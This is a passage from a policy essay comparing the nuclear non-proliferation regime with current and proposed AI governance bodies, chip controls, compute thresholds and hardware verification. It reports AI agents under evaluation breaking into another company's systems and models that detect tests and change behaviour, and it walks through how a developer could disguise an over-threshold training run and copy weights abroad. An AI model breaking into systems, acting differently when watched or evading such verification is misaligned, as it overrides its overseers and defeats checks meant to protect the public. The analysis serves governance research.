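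Despite its name, this body would be much stronger than the IAEA, which cannot order a country to shut down a reactor. Its advantage is that it could act on its own inspectors' findings without waiting for a second institution. However, governments would have to give a single authority power over some of their most valuable companies, and perhaps over their own military projects. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single solution had faded because the problems and actors were too varied and relations between the great powers were too poor.

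Some still want a common centre. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) treats fragmentation as a problem to overcome and recommends a framework centred on the UN. It also criticises export controls as a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, and most of the contributors came from Chinese institutions and companies. A UN-centred framework would appeal to Beijing because China has a vote throughout the UN and a veto in the Security Council, but would have no say in an alliance of chip exporters.

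Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes an international body in the IAEA's role and would have chips help to carry out the inspection. Belfield and O'Keefe instead use access to chips as a reward for good regulation. Gomes worries that restricting access to AI will push poorer countries towards smuggled chips and unsupervised models, so he would let models circulate widely and build checks into the hardware that runs them.

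### The missing functions

The table compares the four most detailed proposals with the main tasks of the nuclear regime.

| Nuclear function | Belfield | Ho and colleagues | Klein and Patrick | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | International AI Agency | Governance Organization, possibly | Self-reporting and peer review first | Central organization and peer evaluation |
| Export control | Secure Chips Agreement | Existing chip controls | Possible supplier group | Coordination among members |
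| Worldwide monitoring for a banned act | No body | No body | No body | No body; members' own intelligence |
| Review of the whole bargain | No body; AI summits come closest | No body | No body; peer review of national standards | No body |
| Checks on the leading powers | Agency might oversee the joint project | Left to possible later agreements | Voluntary confidence-building measures | Mainly each state's own regulation |

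None of the four proposals explains why it has no counterpart to the CTBTO. Ho and colleagues mention detecting large data centres, but only as part of inspection. Belfield's remote checks would work on chips that the agency already knew about.

The likely reason is that none of these plans bans the same act for everyone, so a worldwide monitor would have nothing definite to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) comes closer to a test ban. It proposes a global system that could halt all training runs above a set amount of compute. The system would make the rules, enforce them and verify compliance. The paper argues that these functions depend on each other, because enforcement without verification invites secret evasion, and verifiers need clear rules to check against. The system would find evaders mainly by tracing chips from the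 factory to the user, rather than by detecting runs with remote sensors.

The AI plans lack a review conference for a similar reason. NPT parties meet to judge a bargain in which the nuclear-weapon states also made promises, and most of the AI plans require no comparable promise from the leading countries. O'Keefe's plan is an exception, because the countries that gain most from AI would owe the others a share of the benefits. But the inspections and peer evaluations he describes are meant to check compliance with safety standards, and the recipients would have no forum in which to complain if the benefits did not arrive.

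The proposals are more open about their gaps when they discuss the leading powers. Belfield suggests that rivals might one day need "a new START for AI", with inspections like those the United States and Russia used for their missiles, but says this is beyond the scope of his paper. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. Klein and Patrick recommend modest steps such as codes of conduct and information exchanges, because the United States and China are racing each other and have not reached the mutual vulnerability that led the superpowers to arms control. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than private ones.

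Withholding chips would not easily discipline the United States, because it helps control the supply. Its allies have some leverage, since it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield considers whether they could use this leverage to start a rival project if the United States shut them out. He doubts the threat would be very credible, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China.

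## How are these functions divided among AI bodies now?

As of December 2026, AI governance includes two UN bodies, a network of government testing institutes and national controls on chip exports. It has no international inspectors and no treaty that limits frontier models. Governments planned the two UN bodies as a pair but started everything else separately, with different groups of countries.

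| Function | Nuclear body | AI counterpart | What the counterpart can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | No close equivalent | UN scientific panel | Publish findings |
| Political review | NPT review conference | UN Global Dialogue, AI summits | Discuss and issue voluntary declarations |
| Technical monitoring | CTBTO | Network of testing institutes | Compare methods and run joint tests |
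| Export control | Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | National chip rules | Refuse licences |
| Incident alerts | IAEA | US–China channel, proposed in September 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Inspection | IAEA | None | Nothing |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks but not its military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments discuss what to do about AI.

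The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The two votes against came from the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, and Paraguay. The panel first met on 3 March and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report* says that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

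Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that the first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with an agenda ranging from AI's risks to unequal access. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

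By design, scientists report first and governments then discuss the findings. NPT review conferences have no scientific panel of their own, but their delegates can accuse one another of breaking the treaty. The Dialogue has no treaty against which to judge anyone's conduct.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. The first, released on 21 September, covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI system, and says all were present in this incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel said that stopping these agents gave no assurance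 about more capable ones, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

A few months is fast for a UN body. But the panel depends on what others disclose, because it cannot demand records from a company the way the IAEA can from a state under safeguards.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points to a different weakness. Governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the article that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance the two. The American vote against the panel suggests that the balance will be hard to keep.

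### The summits and the Paris Call

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host can change the agenda. At Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. At Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

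A smaller meeting outside the series produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. The text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

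The number of signatories depends on the date and the source. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The declaration stayed open for signature, and two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

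The absences matter more than the exact number of signatories. When Stanciuc wrote, several leading developers had signed, but Google, Meta and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the talks.

Macron has since argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the declaration's principles. In the nuclear regime suppliers set conditions for buyers, but under this proposal the countries that buy AI services would set conditions for the companies that sell them. This could give countries without frontier developers some influence, if enough of them acted together and were prepared to do without the best models.

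### Testing with the developer's consent

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. The United States launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The first joint exercise of what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science examined whether different teams would get comparable results from the same model. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The Paris signatories said the network could help make test results comparable and available to more countries.

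So far the network is more like the seismologists who developed methods for the test ban before there was a treaty than like the CTBTO. A seismic station can record an explosion in another country without that country's permission, but an institute can test most frontier models only if the developer grants access. Llama 3.1 was an exception, because Meta had published its weights and anyone could test it. The network also has no equivalent of the IAEA's Board to judge what the testers find. If an institute finds a dangerous capability, its own government decides what to do, and other governments may never hear of it.

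### Chip controls

Of these functions, export control has the most legal force. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell chips above set performance levels, and the equipment to make them, to China. It tightened the rules a year later. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some chipmaking machines in 2023.

Each government controls exports under its own law. To agree on common rules, the United States has dealt directly with its allies rather than through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block new rules. Nuclear exporters met outside the NPT in 1975 for a similar reason, since France would not accept rules tied to the treaty.

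The NSG's rule on full-scope safeguards makes nuclear sales depend on the buyer's conduct, whereas the chip rules depend mainly on the buyer's country and how powerful the chip is. Passing a safety test would not let a Chinese company buy chips without restriction, and no international body could certify that it had passed.

The conditions can also change with American trade policy. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. He did not ask China for any commitment on how it develops AI.

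It is hard to tell how well the chip controls work. nuclear-news' *US proposes AI alert system with China* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have released systems that compete with leading American models, often at a lower price. So the controls have not stopped China, but its companies might have got further with unlimited chips. China accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly, much as many developing countries complain about the NSG.

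### Who gets the warning?

Bessent proposed the US–China alert system on 20 September 2026, after talks with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Each country would notify the other when an AI incident became serious enough to threaten national security. Experts thought such incidents could include AI-enabled cyberattacks and major model failures.

The Paris signatories also discussed alerts. They want companies and governments to share timely information on serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Guterres has also asked countries to be more open about incidents and near misses.

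These efforts would cover different countries. At a summit in Barbados in November, the prime minister, Mia Mottley, told an interviewer that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A channel between the United States and China would not require either government to tell Barbados about such an agent.

Governments moved faster after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. By September they had adopted a convention that requires states to notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, of any nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. They already had an agency that could host the talks and pass on the warnings, whereas AI governance has no such agency.

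### Proposals for an inspector

No international body has the right to enter a data centre or examine a frontier model. The closest equivalent is a regional body, the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can demand information about general-purpose models on the EU market, evaluate them and fine their providers. Euratom was in a somewhat similar position in the 1960s, when it inspected nuclear material in Western Europe before the NPT made the IAEA responsible for verification. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not establish an inspectorate.

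Pressure for stronger oversight grew in autumn 2026. UN News reported that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017 (*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, Global Issues, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

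Two days after that call appeared, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Both asked for outside checks, according to the account in *Waffling at the UN* (Kampmark, 2026), which dismisses their speeches as salesmanship. Altman wanted common standards that would let states compare evidence and verify compliance. Amodei proposed placing external evaluators, whom he compared to food inspectors, inside AI companies.

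The American government has taken a different approach. At the end of September, technology executives signed an accord after a White House meeting. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) calls the accord "morally binding", and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation.

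Guterres made the most ambitious official request on 23 November, at the end of the summit in Barbados. He asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot do this alone. He did not specify who would provide the oversight or whether it would include inspections.

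A year may be enough for a declaration, but the IAEA first carried out a safeguards inspection more than eight years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start negotiating.

### A division of labour or separate starts?

The AI bodies were mostly set up separately. The UN panel and Dialogue deliberately divide their work, but no one has arranged for the testing institutes to advise chip exporters or for incident reports to reach the panel.

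Neither the nuclear bodies nor the AI bodies were set up under a general plan. But the IAEA came before the NPT, the NSG and the CTBTO, so the NPT's drafters and the nuclear exporters could rely on its inspections. In AI, export controls came first and there is still no inspector. Even if the United States and its allies wanted to offer chips in return for safe practices, as Belfield proposes, they would first have to agree on a standard and find someone to check compliance.

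These bodies have different members, which makes their functions harder to combine. The United States helped found the testing network and leads on chip controls, but it opposed the panel's appointment and did not join the Paris Call at its launch. China was not a founding member of the network and is the main target of the chip controls. In July 2026, China joined Russia and 27 other countries in founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which promotes wider access to AI. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from its first year.

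Another gap lies between civil and military AI. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the line between them is blurring, and urged governments to build on the panel and the Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither body's mandate covers military AI. IAEA safeguards also leave military programmes largely alone, but they do monitor the line between civil and military use, which no one does for an AI model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies.

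## Where does the nuclear division of functions fail to fit AI?

The nuclear division of functions fits AI worst where the nuclear bodies are most independent of one another. The IAEA can weigh plutonium, and the CTBTO can record an explosion, without relying on another organization. An AI inspector would seldom have such complete evidence, so separate bodies would each have only part of the evidence in a case. Other mismatches, above all the ease of copying a finished model, would be just as much of a problem for a single agency.

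### Why the nuclear tasks come apart

A task suits a separate organization if the staff can answer their main question from evidence they collect themselves, as they usually can in the nuclear field.

Safeguards inspectors measure nuclear material, and they know from IAEA figures how large a discrepancy matters and how often to look for one. A "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make a first bomb after allowing for losses along the way, is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. The agency also aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn either into weapon parts in a few weeks.

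Distant stations can record the waves from a nuclear explosion. Exports cross a border and can be checked against a list, so a licensing officer can recognise a centrifuge part without knowing how much plutonium the buyer holds.

The independence of the nuclear bodies has limits. The IAEA needed satellite pictures from outside the agency to find North Korea's hidden waste sites, and nuclear exporters have relied on IAEA inspections since 1992. Weighing nuclear material is also imperfect, and a 1 per cent error at a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year comes to ten significant quantities. But each body starts with evidence that can be interpreted on its own.

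Chip export controls are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear controls on materials and equipment. Chips are physical goods, and a government can list them by performance and license their sale without knowing what any model can do. Once a company has installed them, though, a data centre doing forbidden work looks much like one doing permitted work, and it produces a file rather than a physical good.

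### One secret model, four bodies

Suppose governments agree that nobody may use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model without approval. They create four AI bodies modeled on those in the nuclear regime: an inspectorate, a worldwide monitoring body, a group of chip exporters and a review conference.

A company owns 100,000 chips, all legally imported, and wants to train a model with twice the permitted compute. If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, half of them can finish the training in about 116 days. The company declares four separate experiments, each using half the permitted compute. Each one actually starts from the weights the previous one produced, so together they train a single model.

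The company then copies the weights to a data centre in a country outside the agreement. If the model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. A line carrying 10 gigabits a second can send it in about 13 minutes.

| Body | What it would see | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporters | 100,000 licensed chips, sold to an approved buyer | The inspectors' findings on how the company uses them |
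| Monitoring body | A known data centre drawing its usual 140 megawatts or so | The company's declarations, to tell training from customer service |
| Inspectorate | Four declared runs, each at half the limit | Power records or a tip that points to one long run |
| Review conference | Nothing until someone reports a breach | A finding and the evidence for it |

The case could first go wrong between the monitoring body and the inspectorate, because each holds only part of the evidence. The monitors have a record of four months of steady activity, and the inspectors have four declarations of separate runs. Someone with both might suspect a single run, but to prove it, inspectors would have to compare the weights at the end of each declared run with those at the start of the next.

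One proposal would have chips save the weights at intervals during training and record a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that inspectors could later check parts of the run. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has yet developed a version that is both provably secure and efficient.

Even if the inspectors prove the breach a few months later, the copy of the model is already abroad. Exporters can refuse to sell the company more chips, and its government can make it delete the original. But the copy could run on one or two eight-chip servers, which is too few chips for exporters to notice. The problem is that no body has the job of finding the copy, not that the jobs are divided. A single agency doing all four jobs might have spotted the disguised run sooner, but it would have had no better way to get the copy back.

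### Weights that anyone can copy

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023) made the copying of AI central to their objection. Lewis knew the nuclear system well, having examined the options for verifying the test ban in the 1990s. They argued that bomb-makers need particular materials, which leave measurable traces, whereas AI is essentially software and nearly impossible to contain.

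Nuclear knowledge has also leaked, through Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and through Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which sold centrifuge designs. But Khan's customers still had to build a plant and run it for years, whereas someone who steals model weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

In the best reply, Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but points out that training one takes huge amounts of equipment and energy. Governments could control the training run, much as they control enrichment, and make companies guard the resulting model. That requires much better security than companies had when he wrote in 2024. None then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Better security also would not stop a company from sending a copy abroad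 itself, as in the example, or publishing its weights for anyone to download.

A leaked copy of a model matters more for some dangers than for others. A country that steals a model to catch up with its rivals may fall behind again within months. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays just as dangerous after a better model appears.

### Private developers and mixed uses

When states built the nuclear regime, they owned most of the risky technology. Private companies lead in AI, and critics doubt that an intergovernmental agency could control them.

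The objection that private firms develop AI is one of the weaker ones. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and a state must give inspectors access even where a private firm runs the plant. Governments could accept the same duty for data centres. Some companies already plan to admit outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, so the plan does not replace a legal right of entry.

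AI's mixed uses are a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and not in itself a weapon. In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible, partly because AI has so many users and can be built into so many systems.

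Röhrlich replies that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was never clear for nuclear technology either. She writes that most nuclear crises centred on opposing views of where the line was, and that governments had to negotiate it. The disputes over Iranian enrichment and Australian submarine fuel support her point.

Still, the nuclear negotiators could set a limit that inspectors could measure. The 2015 deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent, whatever Iran said the uranium was for. Governments could restrict certain uses of AI, but inspecting a model's weights would not show who was using it or for what. Hatz takes a suggestion from the literature to make permitted and restricted systems technically distinguishable, a lesson from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That may work for a weapon with dedicated software, but it would not help much with a general model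 that an army uses to plan operations.

### No explosion to listen for

The CTBTO has a separate job because a nuclear explosion is a distinct event. Training a large model is also an event, and it uses a lot of power. Infrared satellite images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, so a worldwide monitor would have a signal to look for.

It is hard to tell what the chips are doing. Power records alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often they would lead to false alarms. Software that also used network and chip data identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against a company that disguises its work.

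Even a reliable detector of AI training would have to measure the size of each training run. The CTBT avoided that problem by banning nuclear explosions of every size. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned underground tests only above 150 kilotonnes, and the two sides spent years disputing how to estimate yield from seismic waves. An AI agreement with a compute limit would resemble the 1974 treaty, and a run just above the limit would give out almost the same heat as one just below it.

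A separate monitor would therefore be most useful for finding undeclared data centres. For its other tasks, it would have to pass its data to inspectors with access to the company's records.

### Measuring what a model can do

Nuclear material can be measured in kilograms, which are the same everywhere, but AI capability has no such unit. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that researchers lack a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. They can rank models on a test without knowing whether a ten-point gain is large or trivial.

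Developers have proposed their own measures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's figures and listing the measure's drawbacks.

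The main difficulty is that later training can greatly change a model's abilities without affecting its loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. The two companies also measure loss on different texts, so an inspector could not directly compare their numbers.

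Testing the finished model is more direct, but the model may detect the test and change its behaviour, whereas plutonium does not behave differently under inspection. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models do this, and that access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

Inspectors could still test for specific dangers without a perfect scale, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help. A success proves that the model has the ability, whatever it scores on other tests, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model may have held back or the testers may have set it up badly.

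Significant quantities also depend on a real-world threshold. A country with enough plutonium for one bomb is in a different position from a country with none. An AI Frontiers article argues that the strategic value of AI instead rises gradually, which would leave negotiators no obvious place to draw a line, though it allows that superintelligence might be an exception.

### The trouble with 10<sup>26</sup>

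Regulators turned to compute because they wanted to identify dangerous models before training. Belfield concedes that rules tied to capabilities would be more direct, but a model's capabilities are often unknown until after training. He treats 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expects the threshold to rise, because the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030.

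Kaplan's disclosure undercuts that plan. He wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He attributes this to better algorithms, which Belfield had named as a risk to his own scheme.

Belfield expected the compute threshold to rise, but Anthropic now wants to lower it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for large developers since June. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based on 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss capable models, and that such a rule had left out the Hugging Face incident. The EU's AI Act already uses 10<sup>25</sup>, but Ansari cites researchers who recommended raising it to 10<sup>26</sup>.

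On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One such plan would let developers share new algorithms openly, because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller, unwatched clusters are enough, a secret project becomes easier.

Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not mean all. Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it matters how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Other developers mostly keep their figures secret, and Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. So the disclosure shows that a model can reach the frontier while staying below the old threshold, but not that the most dangerous models stay below it.

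A lower threshold would bring in more developers, because many more companies and governments could afford a run that reached it. At the chip speed used in the example, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and one of 10<sup>25</sup> takes about 2,900. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the larger run costs about $140 million and the smaller one about $14 million.

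Ansari also lists four ways around any threshold for training:

- improve an existing model with a further run that stays below the limit
- transfer skills from a larger model to a smaller one
- enlarge a model after its first training run
- use more compute when the model answers questions instead of when it learns

### Small runs in large data centres

Large developers still need enormous amounts of compute overall. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about seventy runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the assumed price. Inspectors could easily find data centres on this scale, but would then have to work out which jobs inside them broke the rules.

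Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, including its size and purpose. Auditors could then check whether a company that had promised to slow down was moving compute away from research on more capable models. In their example, that research's share of compute falls from 66 to 20 per cent. They say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

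An error of 6 per cent would be small enough to confirm a shift from 66 to 20 per cent, but too large to rule out a single forbidden run. If it applied to all of a company's $40 billion annual compute spending, the error would amount to $2.4 billion, or the cost of about seventeen runs at the old threshold. Inspectors can therefore probably verify a limit on a company's total research effort more easily than a limit on each model.

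### What the chips themselves could prove

Two widely cited works defend verification through hardware. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control, as Hatz summarises it, argues that governments could reduce the problems of verifying AI treaties to a level they have handled before, provided they concentrate on chips and develop verification methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that chips offer a means of controlling AI that data and algorithms do not, because chips are tangible and few companies make them. They also acknowledged that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

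Ansari examined what engineers could actually build. He rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives some of them.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections, rough power monitoring |
| Near-term | Registries of chips, checks on a chip's location by timing its replies |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a company trained a model, built-in off-switches |
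| Speculative | Approval codes from several governments before a large run can start |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and the firmware gives access to them. The chip also has a protected area that can be used to verify the work done there, but when Ansari wrote in April 2026, this did not work across many chips at once, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips.

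These findings weaken Baker's case without refuting it. Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. IAEA seals work this way. Inspections also need no new chips, so governments could start with auditors and records and add better hardware later. The ratings come from published work, so they may miss secret prototypes.

### Can an agreement keep up?

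Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years later, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, more countries may make advanced chips, which would weaken the exporters' control. McCandlish expects progress to speed up even without larger training runs, as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

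Belfield fairly answers that the nuclear regime also started small. But in the IAEA's early years, the amount of material needed for a bomb did not fall every year, so a rule that took five years to negotiate was still likely to make sense when it took effect. An AI agreement would need a quick way to change its thresholds, and governments may hesitate to sign a treaty whose limits others can later alter.

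Handovers make the problem worse. The IAEA Board's two votes on Iran were almost fifteen months apart. In that time, the company in the example could have trained nearly four models of the same size, one after another.

### Does the analogy have to fit to be useful?

AI Frontiers concludes that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from better models, such as aviation standards or the approval of medicines. Afina and Lewis also suggest medicines regulation as a model, along with the UN's climate panel for scientific advice.

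Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and she defends the comparison without claiming that the technologies are alike. She finds that it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, helps them identify approaches likely to fail, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. None of these uses requires a close match. She argues that researchers also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

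This is persuasive, but Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her sample was bound to contain people who found it useful. We can't tell from the sample whether they learned more from nuclear history than they would have from aviation or finance. A researcher also has to understand AI fairly well already to know why a nuclear tool would fail for it. The history is mostly useful as a source of questions, such as whether inspectors could recognise a violation from their own evidence.

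The critics are right that a nuclear institution should not be copied whole, but some of their alternatives would also be hard to enforce on AI. A regulator modelled on medicines approval could keep a model off its own country's market, but it could not recall a copy from a server abroad. Aviation standards work partly because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and the country where it lands can enforce them.

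### Which failures count against division?

A failure counts against dividing the work only if a single agency would have done better. The table applies that test to the main mismatches.

| Mismatch | Would one agency do better? | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can copy | No; a copy abroad is out of its reach too | Any control that starts after training |
| Private developers | No | Neither, if governments answer for their companies |
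| Mixed civil and military uses | Hardly; it still could not tell the use from the file | Any control based on use |
| No distinct test event | Yes; it could compare power data with declarations | Division |
| Capabilities that are hard to measure | Partly; it could combine results, but the tests would stay imperfect | Both |
| Speed | Partly; it would avoid handovers but not negotiations | Both |

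The case against dividing functions is strongest for the work inside data centres. Anthropic now proposes judging models by several things at once, including their capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much of the work on new AI they do. Each may look acceptable alone, but the combination may look alarming. If three bodies each checked one of them, someone would still have to combine the results.

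As training requires less compute, any control through compute becomes weaker, however governments arrange it. Chip exporters also lose leverage, because they could stop a project that needs 100,000 chips more easily than one that needs 3,000.

Dividing functions among organizations limits what a single break-in can expose, and AI makes this advantage more important. An agency with every developer's logs and access to all their weights would attract thieves, and one break-in could spread the models it was supposed to contain. The nuclear regime has a similar problem with warhead designs. Companies and governments may well refuse to give one organization everything it would need to perform all the functions, even if it could catch cheating more reliably.
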